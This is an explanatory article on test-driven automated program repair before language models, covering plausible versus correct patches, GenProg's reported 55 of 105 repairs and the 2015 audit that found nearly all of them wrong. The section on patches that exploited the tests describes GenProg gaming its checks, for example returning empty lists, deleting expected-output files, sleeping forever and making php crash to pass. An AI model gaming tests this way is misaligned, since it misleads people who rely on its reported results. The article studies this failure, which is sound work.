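# Plausible but incorrect patches in automated program repair before language models

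## How test-driven repair works, and the difference between plausible and correct

Automated program repair is a branch of software engineering that builds tools to fix program defects without a human programmer. The tool takes a faulty program and a criterion for correct behaviour, and produces a patch, which is a change to the program's code. In most of this research, the criterion is a test suite, a collection of inputs each paired with the output the program should produce. The tool tries one change after another until the program passes every test.

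A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, and two studies in 2015 measured how often repair tools produce such programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the published patches of three well-known tools and found nearly all of them incorrect. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) checked patches against a second set of tests that the tools had not used, and found that the patches often broke behaviour that the original tests covered poorly. Both results follow from how the repair loop works.

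### The repair loop

An invented example is a cash machine function that takes an account balance and a requested amount (never negative) and returns the new balance. A customer may withdraw any amount up to the whole balance. If the request is larger, the machine rejects it and the balance is unchanged.

```
1  int withdraw(int balance, int amount) {
2      if (amount >= balance)
3          return balance;
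4      return balance - amount;
5  }
```

The comparison on line 2 is wrong. A customer who has 50 and asks for 50 gets nothing, because `>=` is also true when the two numbers are equal.

A repair tool needs at least one failing test, which exposes the defect. Here that is `withdraw(50, 50)`, which should return 0 and returns 50. It also needs some passing tests, which protect behaviour that already works: say `withdraw(100, 30)`, which returns 70, and `withdraw(80, 0)`, which returns 80. (Many papers call these negative and positive test cases.)

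Passing tests, which the original program already passes, help reject patches that fix the bug but break other behavior. In *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009), Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues explained their method using a small program that computes the greatest common divisor but loops forever when its first argument is zero. The failing test was `gcd(0, 55)`, with 55 as the expected answer. A variant that only prints the second argument and exits passes that test. It also prints 1029 for `gcd(1071, 1029)`, where the correct answer is 21, so a single passing test is enough to reject it. They wrote that real programs would generally need several passing tests.

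The next step is fault localisation, ranking the program's statements by how likely they are to be worth changing. The tool runs the tests on a copy of the program that logs each statement as it executes. Weimer and colleagues gave a statement the full weight of 1.0 if only failing tests reached it, and a small weight such as 0.01 if passing tests reached it too. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) describes two later tools, SPR and Prophet, which prioritise statements that many failing tests and few passing tests execute, and among those, the ones that run late in a failing execution. In `withdraw`, only the failing test reaches line 3, so line 3 ranks first. The mistake is on line 2, which all three tests reach. The ranking determines where the tool looks first, and it can be off by a line or two, or by more.

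The tool then makes candidate patches. The set of candidates it can produce is its search space, which differs a lot between tools. The 2009 method (later known as GenProg) inserts, deletes and swaps whole statements, and takes any new code from elsewhere in the same program. SPR and Prophet can also refine a condition, turning `if (C)` into `if (C && P)`, where the tool works out P itself.

In the last step, acceptance, the tool compiles each candidate, runs it on the tests, and keeps it if it passes them all. In their survey of the field, Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022) summarize the procedure as a loop of a few lines that validates each candidate in the search space against the criterion and stops when one succeeds. This is called generate-and-validate repair. A second family of tools derives a logical constraint from the test runs and uses a solver to construct a patch that satisfies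 it. These tools have the same difficulty because the constraint comes from the same tests.

### Three patches that pass

Suppose the tool can produce three patches for `withdraw`. The boundary patch changes `>=` to `>`. The deletion patch removes lines 2 and 3. The special-case patch narrows the condition to `amount >= balance && balance != 50`. The table shows the output of each version on the three tests and on two inputs that no test covers.

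| Input | Should return | Unpatched | Boundary patch | Deletion patch | Special-case patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(50, 50)`, failing test | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `(100, 30)`, passing test | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| `(80, 0)`, passing test | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| `(20, 50)`, untested | 20 | 20 | 20 | −30 | 20 |
| `(60, 60)`, untested | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

All three patches are plausible, which Qi and colleagues define as producing correct outputs for every input in the validation suite, the tests the tool uses to accept or reject a patch. Only the boundary patch is correct, meaning that it removes the defect and keeps all intended behaviour, whether or not a test covers it. The deletion patch removes the refusal of overdrafts, a feature the bank presumably wanted. It passes because none of the three tests includes a withdrawal larger than the balance.

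It can be hard to tell whether a patch is correct, and Qi and colleagues concede that in general the question may not even be well defined, though they say the right behaviour was clear for the defects they studied. It is also clear in `withdraw`, but only because the intended behaviour is written above the code in plain English, which no tool reads.

Researchers in test-based repair conventionally call a bug "fixed" or "repaired" once some patch makes the whole test suite pass, as Yuan and Banzhaf (2017) explain in *ARJA*, a paper on a repair tool for Java. They also use the more careful term "test-suite adequate patch". A reported count of repaired bugs may therefore be a count of plausible patches rather than correct ones, and the reader has to check which.

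Overfitting is a measurable form of the same problem. Smith and colleagues took the term from machine learning, where a model can do well on its training data and badly on new data. They split the tests into two sets, gave one to the repair tool and held back the other. A patch overfits if it passes the tests used for repair but fails at least one held-out test. The deletion patch overfits if `withdraw(20, 50)` is held out, but not if `withdraw(90, 10)` is the only held-out test, although the patch is equally wrong in both cases. The measured rate of overfitting is therefore at best a lower bound on the rate of incorrect patches, and how close it is to the true rate depends on the held-out tests.

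*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways an overfitting patch can go wrong by dividing the program's inputs into I_bug, on which the unpatched program misbehaves, and I_correct, which contains the rest. For `withdraw`, I_bug contains every request for exactly the full, nonzero balance. Incomplete fixing means that some inputs in I_bug still give wrong results after the patch. Regression introduction means that, because of the patch, some inputs in I_correct now give wrong results. The deletion patch repairs all of I_bug but introduces a regression on every request above the balance. The special-case patch has both faults, since it still refuses a customer who has 60 and wants 60, and it now lets a customer with 50 take out 70.

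### The argument in symbols

Write S for the search space and T for the set of tests. The plausible patches are then

A(T) = { p ∈ S : p passes every test in T }.

Each further test is one more condition that a patch has to meet. It can remove patches from the set but never bring one in:

if T ⊆ T′, then A(T′) ⊆ A(T).

Now write C for the correct patches in S. If every expected output in T is right, a correct patch passes every test, because passing is part of what correct means. So C ⊆ A(T), however many tests T contains. The share of plausible patches that are correct is

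|C| / |A(T)|,

provided that A(T) is not empty.

If the three patches above are the whole search space, the share is 1/3. Adding the test `withdraw(20, 50)`, which the unpatched program already passes, exposes a regression in the deletion patch and raises the share to 1/2. Also adding `withdraw(60, 60)`, which the unpatched program fails, rules out an incomplete fix and leaves only the boundary patch.

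Better tests can raise the share of correct patches only by removing incorrect ones from A(T). They can't add patches to C, which depends on the search space. Suppose a tool can only delete, copy or swap whole statements in `withdraw`. The only comparison available to it is `amount >= balance`, so it can't treat "equal" and "greater" differently, and C is empty. The share of correct patches is then zero under any test suite. Better tests will eventually empty A(T) too, and the tool will return nothing, which is less misleading than a wrong patch but still leaves the bug unrepaired. Qi and colleagues point out that any search-based method needs a search space that contains successful patches.

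Making the search space richer helps less than one would hope, because it adds incorrect patches along with correct ones. If the tool can refine conditions, it can produce `amount != balance`, which is a correct repair. It can also produce `balance != 50`, `amount != 50`, `balance > 50`, `balance > 51` and many similar conditions, all of which pass the original three tests but are wrong. Since the loop stops at the first patch that passes, an incorrect patch tried early keeps the tool from reaching a correct one later. Long and Rinard counted the patches in the search spaces of SPR and Prophet and typically found at most one correct patch per defect among a far larger number of plausible ones. They concluded that a tool needs information beyond the test suite to pick out the correct patch.

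The proviso about right expected outputs matters because tools that generate tests automatically often record whatever the current program does as the expected result. Yu and colleagues point out that on a buggy program, some of these tests will treat the buggy behavior as correct. For `withdraw`, such a tool might record that `withdraw(60, 60)` returns 60. That test would reject the boundary patch and the deletion patch, leaving only the special-case patch.

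### Oracles, crashes and sanitizers

An oracle is whatever decides that 70 is the right answer to `withdraw(100, 30)`. In their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a partial function that maps what a tester does to a program and then observes to either true or false. "Partial" means that the function need not have a value for every case. The three-test suite for `withdraw` gives a verdict on only three inputs, and `withdraw(20, 50)` is not one of them.

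A real oracle D can be compared with a "ground truth" G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable, D(a) ⇒ G(a), and complete if it accepts everything acceptable, G(a) ⇒ D(a). These terms describe single runs, but they can also be applied to whole patches. A test suite with right expected outputs is complete because it accepts every correct patch, but it is rarely sound because it usually accepts some incorrect patches too.

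Some oracles need no expected outputs. Barr and colleagues call an oracle implicit when it checks only for obvious faults, above all crashes. For example, we can agree that an image viewer should not crash on a damaged file without working out what it should display. Security work relies heavily on implicit oracles because vulnerabilities are often found by fuzz testing, which runs a program on huge numbers of mutated inputs and watches for failures. Gao and colleagues suggest automated repair as a natural next stage, to try to fix the vulnerabilities a fuzzer finds.

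The fuzzer outputs a crash reproducer, also known as a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that makes the vulnerable program crash. One example is an image file whose header gives a width of zero, which makes the viewer divide by zero and crash.

Many memory errors do not crash the program, so the tester needs a sanitizer, instrumentation that makes memory errors and similar faults cause visible crashes at run time. For example, a C program that reads one byte past the end of a 16-byte buffer will often read a stray value and keep running. If the program is built with AddressSanitizer, a common sanitizer, it stops at the bad read and reports it.

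A repair tool can use a crash reproducer as its acceptance test and keep any patch that stops the program from crashing on that input. This rule, called the reproducer oracle here, is a weaker check than an ordinary failing test on the same input, because a patch that produces the right output also avoids the crash, but many patches avoid the crash and produce wrong output. In the notation above, A grows. The rule resembles what Qi and colleagues call a weak proxy, which checks for something less than correct output, such as an exit code of 0. By itself it also includes no passing tests, so it would accept a patch that makes the viewer reject every image.

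### Why tests became the specification

Some researchers started from something stronger than tests. Yu and colleagues list preconditions, postconditions and runtime assertions among the oracles that repair tools have used. Qi and colleagues cite AutoFix-E, which repairs programs in Eiffel, a language in which programmers routinely write such contracts into the code.

Most existing software has no contracts. Smith and colleagues noted that few maintained contract systems exist for widely used languages such as C. In March 2014, 43 of the 4,685 Python-related packages in the main Debian repository depended on the most popular Python contract library, as did 144 of 5,594 in Ubuntu. They also doubted that developers could add contracts to some old codebases, which can be so idiosyncratic that they don't follow their own language's specification.

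Test suites, by contrast, already existed. According to Weimer and colleagues, a main advantage of their method was that it worked on off-the-shelf legacy programs with readily available test cases and required no formal specification or annotation. But developers had written those tests mostly for their own use, to check the work of people who already understood what the program was for. Qi and colleagues argue that a suite can be adequate for that purpose and still be too weak for a tool that has little other information about what the program should do.

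## 2009 to 2014: GenProg and the report of 55 repaired bugs out of 105

GenProg, short for Genetic Program Repair, used developers' test suites in this new way on a large scale. Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of New Mexico first presented it in 2009. In 2012 they reported that it had repaired 55 out of 105 bugs in real C programs, for less than $8 each. They counted a bug as repaired if the patched program passed all its tests.

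### How the search works

GenProg uses genetic programming, a search method modelled on biological evolution. It keeps a population of altered copies of the program, called variants, and scores each one by running the tests. It then changes and recombines the highest-scoring variants to make the next generation.

GenProg edits the program's abstract syntax tree, the structure a compiler builds when it parses source code. An `if` statement is one node in this tree, and the statements inside it are nodes below it. GenProg can only change whole statements. It can delete `if (!p) { x = 3; }` or insert a copy elsewhere, but it can't rewrite the condition `!p`. The first version could also swap two statements. In 2012 the researchers dropped the swap, which had proved up to ten times less successful than deleting or inserting, and added a replace edit that overwrites one statement with a copy of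 another.

GenProg takes all new code from the program it is repairing, because a programmer who forgot a check in one place has often written it in another. A bug in nullhttpd, a small web server, is a good example. The code that handles POST requests (the kind that submit data) doesn't check the length that the client declares, so an attacker can overflow a buffer by declaring a negative length. Another function in the program does check the length. *GenProg* (2012), by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, describes the tool's patch, which sent POST data through that function instead.

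The weights from fault localisation control how often each statement changes. In the experiments of Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues (2009), in *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair*, the chance of changing a statement in any one generation was its weight times 0.06. That comes to 6% for a statement that only the failing test reaches and 0.06% for one that passing tests reach too. This narrows the search a great deal. The syntax tree of atris, a Tetris game, has 8,068 statements, and the failing test alone reaches only 34 of the ones GenProg can change. (The researchers later found, on their largest set of bugs, that such a strong bias did not help and that equal weights worked better.)

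The score of a variant P, its fitness, is a weighted count of the tests it passes:

fitness(P) = W₊ × (number of passing tests that P still passes) + W₋ × (number of failing tests that P now passes).

Forrest and colleagues set W₊ to 1 and W₋ to 10, to favour variants that fix the bug. A variant that does not compile scores zero.

A typical population had 40 variants. After each round of scoring, the 2009 version of GenProg discarded the worst 20 and produced 20 new ones by crossover, which combines parts of two programs. It crossed each survivor with the original program, so that code lost to a bad edit could come back. Later versions crossed survivors with each other. GenProg then mutated every variant again. The search ended when a variant passed all the tests, or when it reached its limit on time or generations.

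The variant that passes all the tests usually contains at least ten times as many changes as necessary. GenProg shortens it with delta debugging, a procedure that leaves out groups of changes and reruns the tests to check that they still pass. It stops when removing any one of the remaining changes would make a test fail. Because the tests are the same as before, the procedure also removes any change that matters only on untested inputs.

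### The Zune example

On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's Zune music players froze. The cause was a loop that converts a count of days since the start of 1980 into a year:

```
1   int year = 1980;
2   while (days > 365) {
3       if (isLeapYear(year)) {
4           if (days > 366) {
5               days -= 366;
6               year += 1;
7           }
8       } else {
9           days -= 365;
10          year += 1;
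11      }
12  }
```

Each pass through the loop removes one year's worth of days. On the last day of a leap year, 366 days remain. That is more than 365, so the loop continues, but it is not more than 366, so lines 5 and 6 do not run. The number of days stays the same, and the loop never ends.

Forrest and colleagues used two failing tests, 366 and 10,593 days, for which the program should return 1980 and 2008. Their five passing tests were 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 and 5000 days. With the weights above, the unpatched program scores 5 out of a possible 25. The table follows the variant that eventually became the repair, with scores calculated from the tests it passed.

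| Generation | Changes to the variant | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | the five passing tests | 5 |
| 1 | copies the whole of lines 4–7 in after line 5; inserts `days -= 366` after line 7 | 366 and 1000 | 11 |
| 2 to 5 | none | 366 and 1000 | 11 |
| 6 | deletes line 5 and the copied block; inserts `days -= 366` for the case where line 4 is false | all seven | 25 |

The variant in generation 1 is in most ways a worse program than the original. It gets four of the five previously correct dates wrong, and it gets 1000 days right only by luck, because it removes too many days and adds too many years. But it gains 10 points for passing one of the failing tests, more than it loses for the four dates, so it survives until a second lucky mutation five generations later.

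Compared with the original, the final variant has three changes: the deletion of line 5, the subtraction after line 7, and the extra subtraction for the case where line 4 is false. The tests still pass without the last one, so minimisation removes it. What remains is this:

```
if (isLeapYear(year)) {
    if (days > 366) {
        year += 1;
    }
    days -= 366;
}
```

This patch is correct in general, not just on the seven tested inputs. When more than 366 days remain, it does what the old code did. When exactly 366 remain, it subtracts them and the loop ends with the right year.

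### From 11 programs to 105 bugs

The 2009 work covered 11 programs, including the Zune fragment, Unix utilities, nullhttpd and atris, with more than 60,000 lines of code in total. Most had five passing tests and one failing test. Forrest and colleagues ran GenProg 100 times on each program. It found patches for all of them, with success rates ranging from 5% of runs for flex (a tool that generates text scanners) to 100% for two of the utilities. After minimisation the patches were between 2 and 11 lines long. The researchers deferred the question of how the patches compared in quality with human fixes.

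In the 2012 journal paper, Le Goues and colleagues extended the set to 16 programs and eight kinds of defect, including several security holes with published exploits. On average, 77% of runs produced a patch, and a successful run took about six minutes. Because the researchers had picked these bugs themselves, the results could not show what share of ordinary bugs GenProg would patch.

To answer that, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), collected bugs by a fixed rule. They searched the version histories of open-source C programs for moments when a developer's change made a test pass that had failed before. Each such moment yields a bug that was worth a developer's time, along with at least one failing test. They required at least 50,000 lines of C code, 10 usable tests and 300 stored versions, and took no more than 45 bugs from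 any one program. Eight programs, with 105 bugs, met the conditions:

| Program | What it does | Lines of code | Tests | Bugs | Reported repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fbc | compiler for BASIC | 97,000 | 773 | 3 | 1 |
| gmp | high-precision arithmetic | 145,000 | 146 | 2 | 1 |
| gzip | data compression | 491,000 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| libtiff | image processing | 77,000 | 78 | 24 | 17 |
| lighttpd | web server | 62,000 | 295 | 9 | 5 |
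| php | web programming language | 1,046,000 | 8,471 | 44 | 28 |
| python | programming language | 407,000 | 355 | 11 | 1 |
| wireshark | network analysis | 2,814,000 | 63 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | | 5,139,000 | 10,193 | 105 | 55 |

At this size, the old design's population of full syntax trees did not fit into the memory of the rented machines for at least 36 of the bugs, so the new version stored each variant as a list of edits. Crossover joined the lists of two parents and then dropped each edit with a probability of one half. To save time, GenProg scored variants on all the failing tests but only a random tenth of the suite's tests, and ran the full suite only on the best-scoring variants. A failing test now counted twice as much as a passing one.

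For each bug, the researchers started ten searches in parallel on Amazon's cloud service, each with 40 variants and a limit of 10 generations or 12 hours. All ten stopped as soon as one found a patch. GenProg produced patches for 55 of the 105 bugs (52%), including at least one bug in every program. A successful search took 96 minutes on average, including an hour waiting for cheap machines to start. The whole experiment cost $403, or $7.32 per repair, including the cost of the 50 failures. The paper's subtitle rounds this up to $8.

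GenProg made 45 of its 55 repairs in two programs, php and libtiff, and patched 10 of the 37 bugs in the other six programs. It was somewhat less successful on bugs whose human fix changed many files, but the researchers found no link between its success and a bug's severity.

There was little evidence that the patches were good. Le Goues and colleagues compared GenProg's patch with the human one in detail for only two bugs. In the first, six Python tests failed over whether the year "70" means 1970 or the year 70. The developers had removed 17 lines of special processing, along with a lookup table and a flag. GenProg correctly removed the same 17 lines but left the table and flag behind, unused and harmless. In the second, php sometimes freed memory that was still in use, and GenProg's patch was clumsier than the human one but had the same logical effect. From these two cases, the researchers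 suggested that GenProg's repairs are often functionally equivalent to human ones. When they let all ten searches run to the end, they got 318 distinct patches for the 55 bugs, and they wrote that they had not inspected all of these by hand. In 2015, other researchers re-examined the reported repairs and found that nearly all of them were wrong.

They did say that developers must inspect the patches before using them. They also quoted Robert O'Callahan, a lead engineer at Mozilla, who said the price would be "incredibly cheap" if it carried over to his project, but warned that the fix had to be the right one.

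### Why one failing test gives the search almost no direction

Evolutionary search works well when partial solutions score higher than candidates that have made no progress, because the search can then follow the gradient in the scores. A single failing test provides almost no gradient, since a patch either passes it or fails it.

If a program has five passing tests weighted 1 each and one failing test weighted 10, the unpatched program scores 5. A variant that still fails the failing test can score at most 5, however close it is to a fix. A variant that passes all six tests scores 15, which ends the search. Only variants that pass the failing test but break another score between 5 and 15. Selection can therefore help to fix what such a variant breaks, but not to find the variant in the first place.

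Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer acknowledged in *Current challenges in automatic software repair* (2013) that each test gives GenProg only "a binary signal". Their example is a bug that needs two new statements, one to lock a shared variable before the program uses it and one to unlock it afterwards. A variant with only the lock is half of a correct patch, but it will probably hang because nothing releases the lock. It would then score worse than the unpatched program, and GenProg would be likely to discard it.

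In 2009, Forrest and colleagues reran the Zune example with 20 passing and 4 failing tests, all weighted equally, so the unpatched program scored 20. The population's average score stayed below 20 in every generation. Most variants were worse than the original program, and fitness fell before recovering as the search reached a repair. Adding tests raised the success rate only slightly, from 72% with 7 tests to 75% with 24, while the average time to find a repair rose from 56 to 641 seconds.

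For 5 of the 11 programs, successful runs took fewer than two generations on average. For two of them, a dictionary lookup tool and a text-processing utility, the average was exactly one, so the patch was among the first random mutations, before any selection or crossover. Forrest and colleagues also tried two different kinds of crossover and got comparable results from both. They suggested as an explanation that crossover might not contribute enough to matter.

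One possible remedy is a finer score that measures how close a variant is to passing. The GenProg researchers tried to build one from program invariants, conditions that hold whenever a program runs normally, such as a counter never going below zero. Their score was more accurate than test results alone in one case study, but they could not get it to work for other bugs and programs.

If the score gives so little guidance, random guessing should do about as well. Yuhua Qi, Xiaoguang Mao and colleagues tested this in *The Strength of Random Search on Automated Program Repair* (2014). Their tool, RSRepair, makes the same kinds of edits as GenProg, but instead of evolving a population, it creates each candidate by randomly editing the original program. They reported patches for all 24 bugs they tested, usually after fewer attempts than GenProg needed. GenProg had already patched all of these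 bugs, so the result shows that evolution was unnecessary for them, but it doesn't show how many bugs random search can fix in general.

Weimer, Fry and Forrest, two of them from the original GenProg team, removed the randomness as well. Their tool AE (2013) tries single edits in a fixed order and skips any edit that a program analysis can show to be equivalent to one already tried. They reported patches for 54 of the same 105 bugs, one fewer than GenProg. This similarity suggests that the number of patched bugs depended less on the search method than on what the tools shared. Both made small edits with borrowed code and used the same tests to decide when to stop.

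### Patches that exploited the tests

The GenProg researchers knew early on that the tool would take shortcuts if the tests allowed them. When they ran it on the nullhttpd bug without a test for POST requests, its patch removed POST support from the server. Weimer (2013) said in his keynote talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, that this happened on GenProg's first day, with five passing tests, and that adding a sixth produced a good repair. He compared automated repair to a whiny child who, when told to get into the bathtub, points out that nobody mentioned washing.

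His talk included a list of stranger cases, some of which reappear in Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand stories from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms:

- MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's patch made the program always return an empty list, which is never out of order.
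- In another experiment the tests compared a program's output with the correct output, stored in a file. One variant deleted the stored files. Since the test gave full marks when they were missing, that variant and all the others in the population suddenly had perfect scores. Lehman and colleagues do not say which tool this was, but Weimer lists it among GenProg's repairs of binary and assembly code, where the patch also made the program output nothing.
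- A limit on processor time was meant to catch programs stuck in endless loops. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time.
- GenProg and the test scripts of php disagreed about how to read a program's exit status, so a crash could register as a pass. GenProg's patch made php crash every time. This one is in Weimer's talk only.

These are anecdotes, and neither source indicates how often such things happened. Lehman and colleagues add that in every case the researchers closed the loophole and eventually got properly repaired programs. That is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on somebody noticing the fault, which is easy when a sorting program returns nothing but harder when a server has lost a feature that nobody has needed yet.

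Le Goues and colleagues describe some patches of this quieter kind in their 2012 journal paper. An attacker could exploit an overflow in php's code for replacing a single character in a string with other text. GenProg's patch disabled single-character replacement, so php returned the string unchanged. The three passing tests, which the researchers had written by hand, did not cover single-character replacement. In openldap, a directory server, the patch deleted a whole loop that handled large tag numbers, leaving the server able to handle only 127 different tags. The researchers considered both patches acceptable under the circumstances, the second because openldap defines only about 30 tags.

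Weimer advised asking, before using a test for repair, whether a program that is empty, loops forever or always crashes could pass it. An empty program would pass a test that only checks that some bad string is absent from the output. He also described the quality of a repair as the minimum of the quality of the technique and that of the test suite, and added that for the time being the researchers trusted whoever supplied the tests.

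### A rival's count, and two studies with human judges

In 2013 a competing group reported a much lower figure for GenProg. In *Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches*, Kim, Nam and colleagues introduced PAR, a tool that fills in templates based on common human fixes, such as adding a null pointer check. They tested both tools on 119 bugs in Java programs and reported patches for 27 with PAR and 16 with GenProg. GenProg's rate was 13%, compared with 52% in the 2012 study. The two rates are hard to compare, because the bugs and the language were different and GenProg was built for C. But both count plausible patches, and the gap between them shows how much a repair rate depends on the choice of bugs and tests.

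Kim and colleagues also asked students and developers which patches they would accept, and found PAR's more acceptable than GenProg's. In a 2014 essay, Martin Monperrus strongly disagreed with this way of judging repair tools. He argued that understandability and correctness are separate criteria for a patch, and that they can conflict. If a tool applies patches automatically, it matters little whether they look natural to a programmer, and a patch that looks natural can still be wrong.

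In *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability* (2012), Fry, Landau and Weimer tested how well more than 150 people understood code with either human-written patches or patches generated by GenProg. People did slightly worse with the machine-generated patches, but slightly better once the researchers added automatically written documentation. Le Goues and colleagues cited the study in their 2013 review as a sign of success, saying that the patched software was just as maintainable by humans. But the experiment tested understanding of the patched code and did not test whether the patches were correct, an omission that researchers pointed out in 2015.

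## 2015: Re-running the published patches

By 2015 other researchers had compared their own tools with GenProg, run experiments on its patches and tried to explain its success, but apparently nobody had systematically checked whether the patches were correct. Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard of MIT looked for such a check and found none, so they retested the published patches of GenProg and of RSRepair and AE, the two later tools tried on the same bugs.

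They first checked whether each patch passed the tests in the validation suite. They applied the patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Most of the patches failed, even though all three tools are supposed to accept a patch only if it passes these tests.

The audit was possible because the GenProg researchers had put online the programs' source code, the tests, the patches from all ten searches for each bug, and a virtual machine to run them on. The RSRepair and AE patches were also public. Qi and colleagues wanted to include PAR, the template-based tool, but could not get its patches despite repeated requests.

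### The corrected counts

Qi and colleagues tested all 414 published GenProg patches. The GenProg researchers had counted 318 distinct patches, so the 414 presumably include duplicates. For RSRepair, they tested the first five patches for each of 24 bugs, on which the RSRepair team had run 100 searches each. AE had produced one patch per bug.

| Tool | Patches tested | Plausible | Correct | Bugs reported repaired | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
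|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Only 27% of GenProg's published patches were plausible, and just over 1% were correct. For 37 of the 55 bugs with published patches, none of the patches passed the test suite. Counting only correct repairs raises the cost per repair from $7.32 to about $200.

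The correct patches cover only three bugs. All three tools correctly patched one in Python and one in php, and AE correctly patched a second one in php. The Python bug is the two-digit-year case, one of two examples from which the GenProg researchers suggested in 2012 that GenProg's repairs were often equivalent to human ones. It is also one of only two bugs that GenProg patched correctly. Qi and colleagues point out that GenProg found the patch in the other 2012 example with the help of annotations from a user.

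### How wrong output passed

The implausible patches passed because many of the tests did not check for correct output. In this benchmark, a test script runs a test case, such as a small php program or an image to convert, and reports a pass or a fail. A test harness runs the scripts on each candidate patch and reports the result to GenProg. As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, the developers of php, libtiff and the other programs wrote the test cases and scripts for their own use, and the GenProg researchers wrote the harnesses.

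The test script for php is itself a php program, so it needs a php interpreter to run it. The harness ran it on the patched interpreter, which was the program under test. A patch could therefore change how the test script behaved, as well as how php behaved on the test. The harness then decided the result in C, roughly like this:

```
int res = system(command) >> 8;
if (res == 0) accept();
```

The `system` function runs a command and returns a status number. The upper 8 bits hold the exit code, which a program sets when it finishes and which is 0 by convention for success. The lower 8 bits show whether the operating system killed the program, for example after an illegal memory access. The operation `>> 8` discards the lower bits. If the script finishes and fails with exit code 1, the status is 256, which becomes 1, and the harness rejects the patch. If a segmentation fault (signal 11) kills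 the script, the status is 11, which becomes 0, and the harness accepts the patch.

A patch could also pass by making the interpreter quit quietly before the script had reported anything. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness of Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation System*, the slides for their conference talk, show a php patch that the harness accepted: `main(){ exit(0); }`. An interpreter with this patch exits at once with code 0 and never runs any php code. Weimer's 2013 talk had described a php patch that exploited a similar confusion over exit codes, but the audit showed that the problem went far beyond one case.

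The libtiff tests had a simpler fault. Of the 78 test scripts, 73 check only that the image tools exit with code 0, so a tool that writes a garbled image and then exits normally passes. The libtiff developers apparently wrote these scripts themselves, and could at least use them to detect when a tool reported an error. But the scripts were close to useless for filtering GenProg's patches. Of the 155 libtiff patches that GenProg accepted, 137 produced wrong output on the test inputs.

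In Qi and colleagues' bug-by-bug results, all 37 of the reported GenProg repairs without a plausible patch are in php and libtiff. Of the 28 reported repairs in php, 5 had a plausible patch, and of the 17 in libtiff, 3 did. All ten reported repairs in the other six programs had at least one. GenProg had seemed far better at php and libtiff than at the rest. When only plausible patches are counted, it did worse on those two programs, patching 8 of their 68 bugs compared with 10 of 37 in the others.

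AE's results have the same pattern. Only 7 of its 22 php patches and 5 of its 17 libtiff patches were plausible, but all 15 of its other patches were. RSRepair used GenProg's test infrastructure, and 70 of the 75 libtiff patches examined were implausible. The RSRepair paper had already reported fewer test runs for individual bugs than there were tests in the suite, too few to have validated any patch.

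Qi and colleagues give two different numbers for GenProg's php patches, 196 and 167. Their combined total of 322 for php and libtiff fits 167, but their overall count of 304 implausible patches fits 196 better. Subtracting the 29 plausible php patches from 196 leaves 167 implausible ones, and adding the 137 from libtiff makes 304. Both versions have 29 plausible php patches, so the counts of plausible and correct patches in the table above are the same either way.

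### Earlier results that relied on the old counts

AE was originally reported to patch one fewer bug than GenProg. On the corrected count, AE had plausible patches for 27 bugs, compared with GenProg's 18. The finding that random search needs fewer attempts than GenProg's evolutionary search also looks weaker. For 14 of the 24 bugs in that comparison, none of the RSRepair patches examined was plausible, so for those bugs the experiment had mostly measured how quickly each method could satisfy a faulty check.

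The audit may also explain why GenProg's repair rate was 52% on C bugs but 13% in the PAR team's Java experiment. Qi and colleagues suggest that weak proxies had inflated the 52% figure. Eighteen of 105 bugs is 17%, which is close to 13%, though this could be a coincidence.

Several papers had asked why GenProg could fix bugs with simple patches when human developers had needed complicated ones. Qi and colleagues answer that the simple patches don't fix the bugs, and that the human patches were complicated because the bugs required it. They also criticize the experiment in which people answered questions about code with GenProg's patches. The researchers who ran it had written that the patches "may be functionally correct" and did not report whether any participant noticed that they were wrong. Qi and colleagues question the value of a study of understandability if it does not reveal such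 obvious errors.

### How they judged correctness

Qi and colleagues studied each plausible patch in the context of the surrounding code. For every one that they judged incorrect, they wrote a new test that exposed the fault. They also compared their verdicts with the developers' own fixes. Each patch they had judged correct behaved in the same way as the developers' fix, and each patch they had judged incorrect behaved differently. The developers' fixed versions also gave the right output on the new tests. (In some cases the fixed version is older than the faulty one, because a developer had broken something that used to work. The fix is then to go back.)

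The second php bug that AE patched was in a function that splits web addresses into their parts, which could go wrong on addresses that contain a question mark. The developers added a block of code just before the assignment `p = pp`. AE copied an existing `if` statement to just after that assignment. The two patches look different, but they have exactly the same behaviour because `p` and `pp` hold the same value after the assignment.

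The verdicts of "incorrect" are better supported than those of "correct". Anyone can run the new test and watch the patched program fail, but a verdict of "correct" depends on someone having read the code properly. If a patch was wrongly judged correct, the true counts of correct patches would be lower than 5, 4 and 3. A critic could argue for higher counts only by disputing the expected output of one of the new tests.

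### Bugs that were not bugs

In a footnote, Qi and colleagues report that in 36 of the benchmark's 105 supposed bugs, the earlier version worked as intended and the developers deliberately changed what the program does. In the Python case, which is one of the 36, the developers removed correct code for two-digit years because they no longer wanted the feature.

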